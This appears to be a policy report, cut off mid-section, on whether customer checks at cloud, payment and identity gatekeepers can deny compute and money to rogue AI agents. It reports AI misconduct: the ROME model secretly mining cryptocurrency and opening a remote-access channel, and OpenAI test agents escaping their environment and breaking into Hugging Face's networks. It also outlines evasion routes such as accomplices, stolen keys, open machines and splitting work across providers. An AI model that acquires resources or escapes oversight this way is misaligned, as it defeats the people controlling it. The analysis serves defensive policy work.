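# Can fixed checks on compute, payments, identity and DNA orders deny resources to rogue AI agents?

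## What a rogue agent must obtain and what counts as denying it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out, such as running code, sending messages or buying services. Most agents work for somebody who can switch them off. A rogue agent pursues a course of action that no responsible person has authorised or can readily stop. It still depends on things that companies sell, and a company can refuse a sale by applying a fixed rule. The company doesn't need its own AI defender to make plans and pursue the agent.

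Suppose a rogue agent has $300 and needs to rent a server because the machine it runs on will go offline next week. A cloud company requires every new customer to provide a working phone number, a payment card and, for larger orders, proof of identity. The agent has no phone, and no bank will issue it a card without a person's name, so it can't spend its $300 there. It can look for a seller that requires less, or for an accomplice, meaning a person who passes a check on the agent's behalf, knowingly or not.

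### What the agent needs, and what each need rests on

A rogue agent first needs compute, because it cannot run without it. An agent that runs its own copy of a model must store the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, and rent specialised chips to compute with them. Weight files are very large, but an agent built on a framework such as OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, can be defined in text files of about 50 KB, according to the Alignment Forum essay *personality self replicators*. Such an agent needs only a modest computer and an account with a company that sells access to a model. The gatekeeper (the supplier or intermediary able to refuse a resource) is therefore the chip-rental company for an agent that carries its own weights, and mainly the model provider for one that buys a model's answers.

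A rogue agent has to pay for compute, so it needs an account that can receive money. Banks and freelance marketplaces ask for a name, but cryptocurrency lets anyone open an account and transfer funds without registration or identification, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes.

Most of the other resources therefore depend on accounts that require an identity. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the real internet for about twelve weeks and told them, in effect, to keep themselves going. The researchers had to create the accounts themselves because sign-up forms, phone verification, CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from programs) and unstable log-ins all assumed a human user. They concluded that an agent cannot obtain an identity or a wallet on its own. The claim about wallets is hard to reconcile with Allen and colleagues,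 unless it means a wallet that ordinary shops and platforms will accept.

To get a physical good such as synthetic DNA, an agent needs money, a customer account, a delivery address and someone to open the parcel. But it can run for years without ordering any DNA, so refusing the order guards against one particular harm without affecting the agent's survival.

The other needs depend on one another. An agent uses compute to work, earns money by working, and spends that money on more compute, and it needs an account at nearly every step. A gatekeeper who blocks any of these steps stops the agent once its savings run out. Blocking is easier when the resource has a chokepoint, a stage that every practical route must pass through and that few suppliers control.

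### The running bill

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token takes arithmetic over the model's weights, so somebody has to pay for chips and electricity for as long as the agent acts. This is unusual in software; an ordinary computer virus costs its author almost nothing per copy. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, calls the cost of computation the only intrinsic limit on agents copying themselves; people and institutions would have to devise most of the other limits.

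Running an agent is expensive even when it does nothing. Early in the OpenLife run, the software woke each agent every five minutes. The agent went straight back to sleep each time, but each waking cost a few cents, and dozens of them a night used up most of the daily budget.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, turn the running bill into a condition. They call an agent self-sovereign if it can earn, hold and spend enough to sustain its own operation without a human sponsor. It pays its way when, over some period such as a day or a week,

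E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

where E[R] is the revenue the agent can expect on average. On the other side stand the cost of running the model (inference), outside tools and services, servers and storage, payment fees, and work wasted on failed attempts.

We can estimate how long the agent with $300 would last by using invented but plausible numbers. Qu and colleagues cite about $1 an hour as a low reported running cost for one recent system, so inference comes to $24 a day. With another $2 for tools, $3 for a server, $1 in fees and $4 for failed attempts, the agent spends $34 a day. If it earns an average of $30 a day from small freelance jobs, it loses $4 a day and its savings last 75 days. If it earns $36 a day, it gains $2 a day and can continue indefinitely, as long as someone keeps selling to it.

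The agent need not meet this threshold every day. Qu and colleagues argue that it would be enough to profit in a narrow line of work, or only in some periods. The agent can use savings to cover the gaps, so a gatekeeper who cuts off its income for a week may achieve nothing if its balance is large. The money also need not come from honest work. An agent that aims only at revenue may find that fraud pays better than freelance work, and both Qu and colleagues and Hyperdimensional predict that some agents will drift toward fraud.

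### How much independence survives a refusal

Qu and colleagues set out four levels on the way to full self-sovereignty.

| Level | What the agent can do | What a supplier's refusal does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Acts over many steps, but a sponsor supplies accounts, compute and payment | Stops it: someone ends the process or revokes its credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Holds and spends its own money and meets the break-even condition | Stops it: it still depends on a particular host or identity-gated account |
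| 3. Replication-persistent | Rents new machines, moves its keys and memory there and resumes | Removes one copy |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also revises its own tactics, tools and code as conditions change | Removes one copy, and the agent adjusts |

A single refusal thus ends an agent at Level 1 or Level 2. At Level 2, shutting down the host stops the agent however much money it has. From Level 3 upward, its survival depends on whether new copies start faster than suppliers take old ones down. To move from Level 2 to Level 3, the agent has to open a second account to buy from, and a customer check when it does so can keep it at Level 2, where one refusal is still enough to stop it.

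Qu and colleagues doubt that gatekeepers can do more than reduce the number of rogue agents. They write that control by cloud companies, platforms or governments "affects prevalence, not existence", because an agent can spread across providers and countries and pay from a crypto wallet. They argue only that this is possible, and don't estimate how many providers would accept such a customer or what they would charge. Their definition requires only that shutdown by "any single actor" be practically difficult, which leaves open what many suppliers could do by refusing together. Prevalence also matters, because a world with ten such agents is safer than one with ten thousand. They reply that a few agents that nobody can shut down might do disproportionate damage, as early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) did. That seems right for some harms but not others, which is one reason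 to measure denial by degree.

An agent's level does not indicate whether it is rogue. Hyperdimensional expects some self-sovereign agents to sell lawful services and bother nobody, while agents at Level 1 have already gone rogue. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing exploited weaknesses in the company's internal test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any person's knowledge or approval. They remained at Level 1 because, as Hyperdimensional stresses, their weights stayed on OpenAI's machines, and they neither copied them nor tried to procure compute elsewhere. Somebody could still have shut them down as a last resort. The incident is strong evidence that agents can go rogue, but since no seller had a request to refuse, it is almost no evidence about whether these agents could have rented a server.

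### Four grades of denial

Denial means keeping a resource from an agent, and it can be done to different degrees. The agent that has $300, spends $34 a day and earns $30 a day shows how they differ.

Total denial means the agent never gets the resource. Every cloud company and model provider it can reach refuses to serve it, so it stops running when its current machine goes offline, with the $300 unspent.

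A delay can have the same result. Suppose the agent has found a host, but the payment company takes ten days to verify new accounts before it pays anything out. The agent keeps spending while it waits, and its money runs out during the ninth day. If it had started with $3,000, it would spend $340 during the wait and keep running. Delay also gives people time to notice that something is wrong, but this helps only if somebody is looking.

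Higher prices make it harder for the agent to break even. If the only sellers willing to deal with it charge a quarter more for inference, its daily inference bill rises from $24 to $30 and its total costs to $40. Its daily loss grows from $4 to $10, so its savings last 30 days instead of 75. An agent earning $36 a day, which previously covered its costs, now loses $4 a day. Raising prices is therefore more effective than it looks against an agent with thin margins, though it would have little effect on one living on the proceeds of a large theft.

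Denial can also limit scale. A company might let unverified customers rent only one small machine. The agent could keep running, but it could not run a hundred copies of itself, which would cost $3,400 a day at $34 each. Whether that limit is enough depends on the harm. It would prevent an attack that needs a hundred copies working at once, but one copy can still send a great many fraudulent emails.

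A check is therefore better judged by how long an agent waited, what it paid and how much computing capacity it got. An agent eventually getting a server does not by itself mean the check failed.

### Where a check ends and an investigation begins

This report considers refusals by non-agentic checks, each of which answers one request and pursues no goal of its own. A check may be a rule (no unverified customer rents more than eight chips), a match against a list of barred names, a cryptographic test that a signature came from the right key, or a classifier, which is a model trained to separate acceptable requests from suspect ones. A classifier counts even if it is a large neural network, because it only takes in a request and returns an answer. A check may also consult records, such as how many orders the same card paid for this week.

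Unlike a fixed check, an investigator can notice that a customer whom one company refused on Monday resembles a customer who opened an account elsewhere on Wednesday. She can ask the other company for its logs and change her approach when the suspect does. An AI system could do her job, but it would then be an agent too, with goals and access of its own that somebody has to oversee. Fixed checks avoid that problem, but they do not look for refused customers elsewhere.

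Many real arrangements combine fixed, non-agentic checks with human judgement. For example, software holds a suspicious order and a staff member decides what to do with it. Anyone measuring how well the fixed checks work has to separate the effect of the hold from the effect of the staff member's decision.

A check can make two kinds of error. Its leak rate is the share of requests it should refuse that it lets through. Its false alarm rate is the share of lawful requests that it wrongly refuses or holds. A company can bring the leak rate to zero by refusing every request, so a check has to be judged on both rates.

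### How near agents are to sustaining themselves

Success rates on the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI still judged models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to get and keep access to new computing resources. The tests cover component tasks and use simulated payment processors and cloud providers where possible, so they measure an agent's skill far better than a real company's willingness to serve it. AISI does not claim that a model that passes every component could replicate from start to finish. The results are about a year old, from the third quarter of 2025, and models have improved a good deal since.

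*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a later review of the research, rates the evidence on autonomous replication as speculative. It cites one 2025 study that makes the ability weakly plausible and another that makes it weakly implausible. Neither study showed an agent replicating for a sustained period, without human help, through a realistic series of obstacles such as acquiring resources and avoiding detection. The review describes a "substantial" gap between doing the component tasks and replicating under realistic constraints.

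Earning enough money to keep running has so far proved harder for AI agents than many people assumed. Masumori and colleagues gave each of their OpenLife agents $600 and let them run until the money was gone. None earned enough to keep going, and from 9 May 2026 the researchers paid each agent an allowance of $15 a day. The first outside income came on day 85, when a stranger paid $5 for a short book of essays that one agent had compiled. The researchers think the agents were not yet equipped for sustained self-directed work, and that the world gives them almost no way to earn money. They also observe that a model can be competent at solving the tasks it is given but much weaker at finding tasks that would keep it running.

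This is the most direct evidence available that ordinary sign-up checks already hold agents back, but it is weaker than it looks. The researchers saw no attempt to get around containment, so they did not learn how well the same barriers would stop an agent that lied to get past them. The models were also older than the leading systems of autumn 2026. Four of the six agents ran on commercial models from Anthropic and Google, one on an OpenAI model and one on a small local model. People also opened accounts for the agents and repaired their failures.

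iLands, a platform that appeared in July 2026, offers a larger and messier case. Its users create agents that must pay for their own running costs, and many of those agents have taken to emailing strangers for paid work, a practice that Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, reports under a fitting title. In a post that Smith (2026) reproduced, the founder, Kaixin Tang, gave some figures. A thousand of the platform's credits buy about a dollar of compute. New agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 credits and spend about 230 a day. That is 23 cents a day, and a starting balance of $3 to $10 lasts somewhere between 13 and 43 days without income. Only 173 of more than 27,000 agents had run out and halted.

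Tang adds that the company covers much of the real cost, and many agents may have been too new to run out of resources, so that low number doesn't show that their businesses are thriving. Individual cases suggest that income is scarce. An agent called Wren asked a local newspaper for $75 for an article; by 29 September it had five days of resources left and had earned nothing, according to Dagens PS's *AI föder AI, medan agenter tigger pengar för ”överlevnad”*. Another agent, Pip, got jobs worth $20 and $50 from strangers after a philosopher at Cambridge and Google DeepMind posted its begging letter online, according to Newmoney's *Πράκτορες AI αναζητούν εργασία*. At the average rate of spending, $20 covers 87 days, so a subsidised agent can break even on one lucky email, whereas an OpenLife agent would spend the same $20 in a day and a third. Whoever sets the price of compute determines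 how much an agent must earn. With iLands, a company sets that price and can also stop the agents.

The newest evidence concerns agents that would not pay for compute. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), an Anthropic study of 12 October, tested whether small models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. Models of 30 billion parameters (weights) or fewer managed many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they combined them. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, GLM-5.2, a larger model whose weights anyone can download, completed the whole sequence in tests that the researchers had simplified by removing some security steps. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2's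 performance on these tests by the end of 2026.

Customer checks don't apply to compute that an agent steals, but gatekeepers would still have some control over such an agent. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator running on household devices to depend on small models and multiply slowly, perhaps taking days to double its numbers. To run a large model quickly, it would need datacenter chips, which it would have to rent or break into.

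## Customer checks at cloud and chip-rental companies

A company that rents out datacenter chips can choose its customers and cut them off at any time. It can use a know-your-customer (KYC) check to find out who a customer is, and who owns the customer if it is a company, before and during service. Banks have run such checks for decades. At cloud companies they are still largely a proposal, although a seller may already do something similar for very large orders to make sure it gets paid.

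### From sign-up to suspension

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapts the banking procedure to rented chips. Its long list of possible requirements is easiest to follow in the order a customer would meet them.

To open an account, a customer typically provides an email address, a phone number and a payment card. These requirements mainly protect the seller from unpaid bills, so a seller that takes payment in advance has little commercial reason to impose them.

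Next the seller establishes the customer's identity. A corporate customer supplies its name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors. Its key staff and beneficial owners supply their full names, dates and places of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identity numbers. Under US rules, a beneficial owner is anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or holds at least 25% of it. The seller compares all this with government registries, then looks for the same names on sanctions lists and on the Entity List, a US register of organisations that face export restrictions.

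Matching names against lists does not stop a rogue agent, because its name is on no list. Before that check, though, the seller requires the customer to be a person with a date of birth or a company with directors. The agent is neither, so it needs an accomplice or false papers, which document and face checks may or may not catch. For corporate customers, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends automated platforms that search company filings for concealed owners. It warns that a platform with old or incomplete data will miss owners who are well hidden.

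The customer then explains in general terms what the chips are for. Avellar and Grunewald would have an auditor compare the explanation with business registers and annual reports. The auditor would flag, for example, a biology laboratory that placed an unusually large order. They rate the effectiveness of this cross-check as low. It may be even less effective against a rogue agent, which could truthfully say that it wants the chips to run a language model.

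Once service begins, the company counts how much computing each customer has used and compares the total with a threshold. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at points such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reaches the threshold without having completed the identity check loses access.

The company also watches for use that doesn't fit the stated purpose. It can see the type of chip, the hours used, how the chips are connected and how much power they draw, because it needs most of this for billing. It generally can't see the customer's code or data. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that classifiers using such signals recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. The customers in those tests were not trying to hide anything, and researchers have not systematically tested the classifiers on customers who are. A rogue agent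 would also mostly be running a model rather than training one, and from outside it would look like any other customer doing the same.

The last step is suspension. A cloud company can switch off a rented chip in the middle of a job, while a government cannot recall an exported one. The company also keeps a record of the customers it refuses, but other providers cannot use that record unless it is shared. Ansari notes that a customer refused by one provider can split the work among several others. Egan and Heim propose that providers share information about suspicious customers, though US competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other. Private set intersection, a cryptographic method, can help by letting two companies find the names they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

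Avellar and Grunewald rate thorough identity checks, and audits of how much compute a provider has supplied, as medium in effectiveness, meaning that a sophisticated customer can get past them. The ratings are based on the two researchers' judgement rather than an experiment, so they don't show how often the checks fail. They also concern companies that evade export controls, which have staff, lawyers and bank accounts that a rogue agent starts without.

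### Why the scheme was built for training runs

Egan and Heim were addressing a different problem. From October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet. They opposed a blanket ban on such rentals because they thought it would drive customers to suppliers outside American influence. They preferred to allow and monitor the rentals, and to cut off particular customers when there was reason to.

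They also wanted the US government to know who was building the most capable models. Training such a model takes an enormous amount of computing in one place, so a cloud company is unlikely to miss the order. They therefore suggested setting the threshold at the amount of computing used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of the time. GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have reached that threshold in 2023, and the companies selling the computing would have been large enough to afford the checks.

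A second reason for the high threshold was that Egan and Heim expected most customers to use either very little compute or vast amounts. If so, a high threshold would seldom catch harmless customers, while a much lower one would overwhelm the government with reports about them. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, include customer checks in a much more ambitious scheme, a worldwide "pause button", but that scheme too targets training runs above a threshold.

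Egan and Heim discuss rogue agents in a footnote. They describe a hypothetical model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more compute to copy itself, and they recommend measures to ensure that those who obtain compute are "legitimate legal entities". Their main text excludes inference. The threshold is therefore poorly suited to the case in the footnote, because a model that only copies itself and keeps running doesn't need a training run.

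Egan and Heim also draw two warnings from banking. When US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers began splitting their transactions into smaller ones, a practice Congress eventually made a crime. Cloud customers could split their computing in the same way to stay below any published threshold. The second warning is about enforcement. Regulators did not enforce the reporting duty from 1972 to 1985, so few banks complied. Reports rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston was penalized $500,000 in 1985. Cloud companies might also fail to comply with a legal duty if regulators don't enforce it.

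### How far below the threshold an agent stays

Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate a customer's total from records they already keep. Avellar and Grunewald give the formula:

operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

Nvidia's H100, a datacenter chip, has a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If an agent runs one at 40% of that rate day and night, the chip performs roughly 1.3 × 10²² operations in a year (about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds). This example sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, and assumes that the seller never resets the count.

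| What one customer rents | Operations per year | Time to a 50% warning | Time to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 chip | 1.3 × 10²² | about 400 years | about 790 years |
| 8 chips (one standard machine) | 1.0 × 10²³ | about 50 years | about 99 years |
| 160 chips (one very large model) | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | about 2.5 years | about 5 years |
| 800 chips (100 copies on 8 chips each) | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | about 6 months | about 1 year |

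Most agents would run short of money long before they reached the threshold. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, eight chips cost $384 a day, which is more than the savings of the agent with $300. That agent spends $34 a day and would need about 4,000 years to spend the $50 million that GPT-4 cost. Only the hundred copies in the last line of the table would come near the threshold within a year, and only if they all rented through the same account.

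The agent does even less useful computation than its chip-hours suggest. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it processes. If the agent's model has 100 billion active parameters and processes 10 million tokens a day, it performs 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a day and would take more than 13,000 years to reach 10²⁵ operations.

A limit on computing speed misses the same cases. The 2023 US executive order required reports about clusters that had fast enough internal connections and could exceed 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100s at full speed.

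Lowering the threshold until it caught a single chip would bring in a great many ordinary customers, which Egan and Heim wanted to avoid. To catch a rogue agent, the check has to happen when a customer opens an account, however small the order. Egan and Heim mention in passing a design that would do this, in which a cloud company runs a light identity check on every customer and fully investigates only those above the threshold. The light check is the part that would matter for rogue agents, but they give it only one sentence.

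Identity checks are harder to apply to inference than to training. A training customer is usually a known firm that signs up for a long job. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that a seller of inference handles huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by other programs. An agent that buys a model's answers may never rent a datacenter chip. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect an AI system that has escaped control, anyone can currently get inference from commercial providers under a pseudonym.

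A provider could instead try to recognise such an agent by its usage. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider automated monitoring for unusual bursts of inference, but doubt that misuse will always take enough computing to stand out from the large amounts lawful customers use. They think monitoring is more promising when combined with other signals, for example when a burst coincides with an alarm from a classifier that reads content, and no verified customer has a legitimate reason for both. An agent that spends $24 a day on inference would not produce a burst.

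### The American rule and its European counterparts

The United States came close to requiring the identity check for small customers. President Trump issued *Executive Order 13984* (Federal Register, 2021) on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. He invoked emergency powers against malicious cyber activity and instructed the Commerce Department to make providers of "infrastructure as a service" verify and record the identity of people who apply for accounts. These providers rent out processing, storage and networks on which customers run their own software. The order was aimed at foreign hackers who rent American servers.

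President Biden used the same emergency powers for an order on AI in October 2023, according to the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023). On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the 2021 order and parts of the 2023 order. According to the law firm Blank Rome, the rule would require providers and their foreign resellers to run a customer identification programme like a bank's. The department could restrict or forbid service to certain foreign persons or places, and providers would have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that might assist cyberattacks.

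The identification programme is the part that would have affected a rogue agent, and it was broad. The proposed definition of an infrastructure product, which Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024) quotes, included free trials, so customers could not have avoided the check by placing small orders. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* adds that the definition covered proxy services and content delivery networks, and that providers would have faced audits and civil and criminal penalties.

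Two limits would have weakened the proposed rule. The duty to verify identity applied only to foreign customers, as Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) explains, and the department could grant exemptions. A rogue agent has no nationality, so its treatment would have depended on the identity it presented. The rule also covered only services on which customers can run software of their choosing, which probably excluded companies that only sell a model's answers. It might therefore have covered the cheap server a small agent rents but not the company that supplies its model.

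The proposal has apparently gone no further. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, listed it as unenacted, based on a copy from March 2025. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a page that pairs proposed rules with their final versions, shows no final version for this one. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on 20 January 2025. Trump's own 2021 order seems to survive, because a Federal Register notice extending the emergency beyond 1 April 2026 lists it as still in effect. The department is therefore still under instruction to write an identity rule but has not finished one.

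As of July 2026, US export law did not directly regulate access to chips through the cloud, according to Avellar and Grunewald. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would let the Commerce Department control such access where it threatened national security or foreign policy. The bill is aimed at foreign rivals, and nothing about it suggests that companies would have to check every small account.

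In Europe, legal duties fall mainly on the companies that build models. The EU's AI Act is in force, and its extra obligations begin when a developer trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. The United Kingdom relies on voluntary arrangements, including tests that its AI Security Institute runs by agreement with developers. Ansari's *Beyond Training* finds that the EU, UK and former US threshold regimes all tie their requirements to training and don't address inference. None of them would require a cloud company in the EU or UK to find out who is behind a new account that rents one chip.

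### Who rents out chips, and what they ask

AI chips come from a few suppliers but quickly pass to many sellers. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro. A few major distributors then pass chips on to many small resellers around the world. Once a reseller has the chips, Nvidia and the server builder are not responsible under US export law for where they go, unless they knew that the reseller meant to divert them. Anyone who ends up owning the chips can rent out their computing power, given a building, electricity and an internet connection.

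Egan and Heim name Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle and Nvidia as the providers with the most advanced computing power and the means to run a serious customer check. They cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, enough for a large training run. US technology companies own most of these sites, and only a minority of the sites hold AI chips. About a quarter of the world's data centres of all kinds are in Europe. With an estimate this wide, a regulator could not yet list every place that would have to refuse a customer.

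Besides the largest cloud companies, there are smaller firms that specialise in renting out graphics chips (GPUs), and marketplaces that match owners of idle machines with people who want to use them. The large companies negotiate big orders through sales staff, who want to know whom they are dealing with, but customers can order a machine or two without talking to sales staff. A small firm loses money every hour its chips sit idle, and a marketplace may never own the machine or meet either party.

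Customer checks at the large clouds can limit the size of a rogue operation, but they do little to prevent a small one. Suppose the large clouds held 90% of all rentable chips and refused every rogue agent. An agent that needed eight chips would still find them in the other 10%, but one that wanted to run a million copies would not find enough.

People who study autonomous replication disagree about this. One side argues that criminals will always find ways to take money, but that spending it on compute is relatively easy to prevent. Renting chips leaves a trail, and a group of agents becomes more visible as it does more work. A cloud company can close an account at any time without proving anything in court, and a government or payment company can press it to do so. An agent that runs only on one large cloud can therefore lose all its compute through a single decision.

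The other side answers that there are too many sellers and that they ask customers for too little information. Many suitable, untracked chips are already in homes, offices and small data centres, and some countries may keep their rules loose to attract business. A cloud company's staff may also be slow to act against a customer who pays on time, even if somebody complains that the customer is an AI. One participant in the debate had rented three machines with eight H100s each the week before, without an identity check. By the arithmetic above, those 24 chips would take about 33 years to reach a threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

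That anecdote shows which checks at least one seller was willing to skip, but the renter was presumably a person with an ordinary means of payment, so it doesn't show whether an agent could have completed the order alone. The OpenLife agents, for instance, needed people to open their accounts. Those who doubt that rogue agents could be shut out completely accept that the world could keep them away from most of the supply, and that they would struggle to compete with lawful companies that own far more chips. The remaining disagreement is about whether denial can be total. Because small orders require so little, the doubters have the stronger argument for now, and the case that checks can limit how much computing power rogue agents get looks fairly strong.

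### Compute without a sale

Everything so far assumes that the agent asks someone for compute. It may instead use someone else's compute without asking, or use hardware it already controls. Then no seller receives an application it could refuse.

Stolen credentials are the simplest case. A cloud customer's programs identify themselves with access keys, which are long secret codes. A request carrying a stolen key looks like the customer's own, so the cloud company's identity check gives no protection even if it correctly identified the account's owner. Better handling of keys does help, because a key that expires within hours is of little use to a thief, and one that permits only a single cheap model limits what the thief can run.

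Some owners leave machines open to the internet with no log-in, including machines set up to run a language model. Anyone who finds one can use it, and only the owner or the company that hosts the machine can close off access.

Customer checks also miss hardware already in private hands, because a person who runs an agent on a graphics card at home buys nothing further except electricity. Ansari observes in *Beyond Training* that developers can now compress capabilities that once needed a cloud into models small enough for consumer machines, which puts those capabilities beyond the reach of cloud companies' checks. This route suits only small models and slow growth, the same limit that Zhou and Freeman found for household devices.

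The best-documented case of an agent diverting compute by itself involved ROME, a model that researchers were training on Alibaba's cloud. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced ROME, describes the incident. Early one morning, the cloud's managed firewall, which compares network traffic with security rules, reported a burst of violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, and some was probing the internal network. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder.

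The violations came back irregularly over several training runs. The researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their own records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had used some of the graphics chips to mine cryptocurrency. In one episode it also opened a remote-access channel from a machine in Alibaba's cloud to an outside address. No one had prompted the agent to do any of this, and its assigned tasks did not require it. The researchers attribute the behavior to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and receives rewards for good results.

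No customer check could have caught ROME, because its developers were the customer and were entitled to use the chips. The firewall, a non-agentic check, caught the traffic but could not identify its source, and the behaviour recurred until people worked out what the alerts had in common. Besides wasting chips, mining turns computing power into money without an employer or a sale, so an agent that stole computing power and could keep the proceeds would gain both computing power and money.

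### A bill that arrives a day late

Cloud customers' bills might expose hijacked compute. *Signals in the Noise* lists billing anomalies among the traces an escaped AI system might leave, and describes infrastructure traces as the most promising kind for anyone with access to the data. Two cases at Amazon Web Services (AWS) show how slow that signal can be. Both come from InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, which draws on practitioners' posts about them.

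A three-person agency normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers took access keys from one of its servers and used them to run Claude models through Bedrock, Amazon's paid service for accessing AI models. The charge for one day was $14,000. The agency had been experimenting with a chatbot on a cheaper model and expected to pay under $100. Its keys gave full access to Bedrock, and AWS had enabled every model by default since 2025.

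In the other case, from May 2026, an operator gave an AI agent full access to his AWS account and told it to scan DN42, a network that hobbyists run for practice. The agent decided that it needed five large servers with 48 processors each, plus supporting equipment, and duplicated the order by repeatedly submitting the same setup instructions. The operator found out a day later, when AWS charged his card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. The hobbyists estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job. The agent was wasteful more than rogue, because its operator had authorised the task, but a rogue agent with a stolen account could spend money the same way.

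In both cases AWS's budget controls lagged behind actual spending. Billing data can be up to 24 hours late, and the tool that enforces a customer's budget relies on that data. A $100 budget therefore triggers a response only when the figures arrive, by which time spending may already have passed $100. The loss is roughly the rate of spending multiplied by the time it takes to stop it. The agency lost about $583 an hour, or $14,000 over a full day. A block after ten minutes would have limited the loss to about $97. At $34 a day, $14,000 would run the small agent from the earlier example for more than 13 months.

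Customers can get faster warnings by setting an alarm on AWS's activity log, which records server starts and model calls within minutes. Someone must be available to respond at any hour, unless the response is automatic. A stronger fix is a rule that AWS applies when a request arrives, such as one that bars the account from starting large servers or using models it doesn't need. InfoQ recommends giving each agent a separate account with such rules, and judges that both incidents would then have ended with AWS refusing a request. These controls have existed for years, but customers have to know about them and switch them on, which a three-person agency may never do.

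The whole theft at the agency could take place within the one-day lag in billing data. The same lag would matter little for the scheme that Egan and Heim designed, because one day is only about 1% of a three-month training run.

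## Controls on payments, bank accounts and cryptocurrency

A rogue agent that finds a company willing to rent it a server still has to pay. Most payments pass through several companies, and any of them can block the payment. Some do so automatically within seconds, while others act only after an employee investigates a complaint, which may take weeks.

### One payment from buyer to seller

Suppose the agent with $300 wants to rent a server for a month for $90. A card payment involves at least five parties, as McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) explain in *Priceless*: the cardholder, the bank that issued the card, a card network such as Visa, the seller's bank and the seller. The seller sends the card number and the price to its own bank, which forwards them over the network to the issuing bank. The issuing bank's software approves or declines the payment while the buyer waits. The money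 usually moves about a day later.

If the agent pays in cryptocurrency instead, it signs a transfer with a secret key. The computers that maintain the blockchain, a shared public ledger, check the signature and the balance and record the transfer. Companies are involved when the agent uses an exchange to swap ordinary money for crypto or back. They are also involved when it uses a stablecoin (a crypto token pegged to a currency), which the issuer can often freeze.

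| Where a payment can stop | What the gatekeeper looks at | Is the refusal automatic? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a bank or card account | The customer's identity | Partly; staff settle doubtful cases |
| Sanctions list | Whether a name matches a listed one | The match is; staff review near matches |
| Transaction rule at the issuing bank | Amount, available funds, country, type of seller | Yes |
| Card network | Whether the seller's goods break the network's rules | No; staff act on complaints |
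| Seller's bank | Whether the seller is too risky to serve | Mostly not |
| Crypto exchange | The customer's identity and where the coins came from | Partly |
| Stablecoin issuer | Whether an address is on the issuer's block list | Yes, once a person has listed the address |

None of the automatic steps is designed to check whether the buyer is a program. If an accomplice lends the agent a card, the issuing bank sees an ordinary customer buying a server. Rules that flag large sums won't help much either, because at $34 a day the agent would need almost ten months to spend $10,000, the amount that triggers a cash report in the United States.

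### Three banks behind most spam

The best evidence that refusing payments can work comes from efforts to stop spam. Businesses known as affiliate programmes sold unlicensed medicines, imitation watches and pirated software. They ran the shops, collected the money and paid freelance advertisers a commission to bring in customers. Many of those advertisers used spam.

In 2011, McCoy and several of his later co-authors published a study of which supplier such a business would find hardest to replace. They gathered nearly a billion web links from spam and traced more than a third of them to 45 programmes. They then attempted 120 purchases, of which 76 were authorised, and the payment records showed which bank had acted for the seller.

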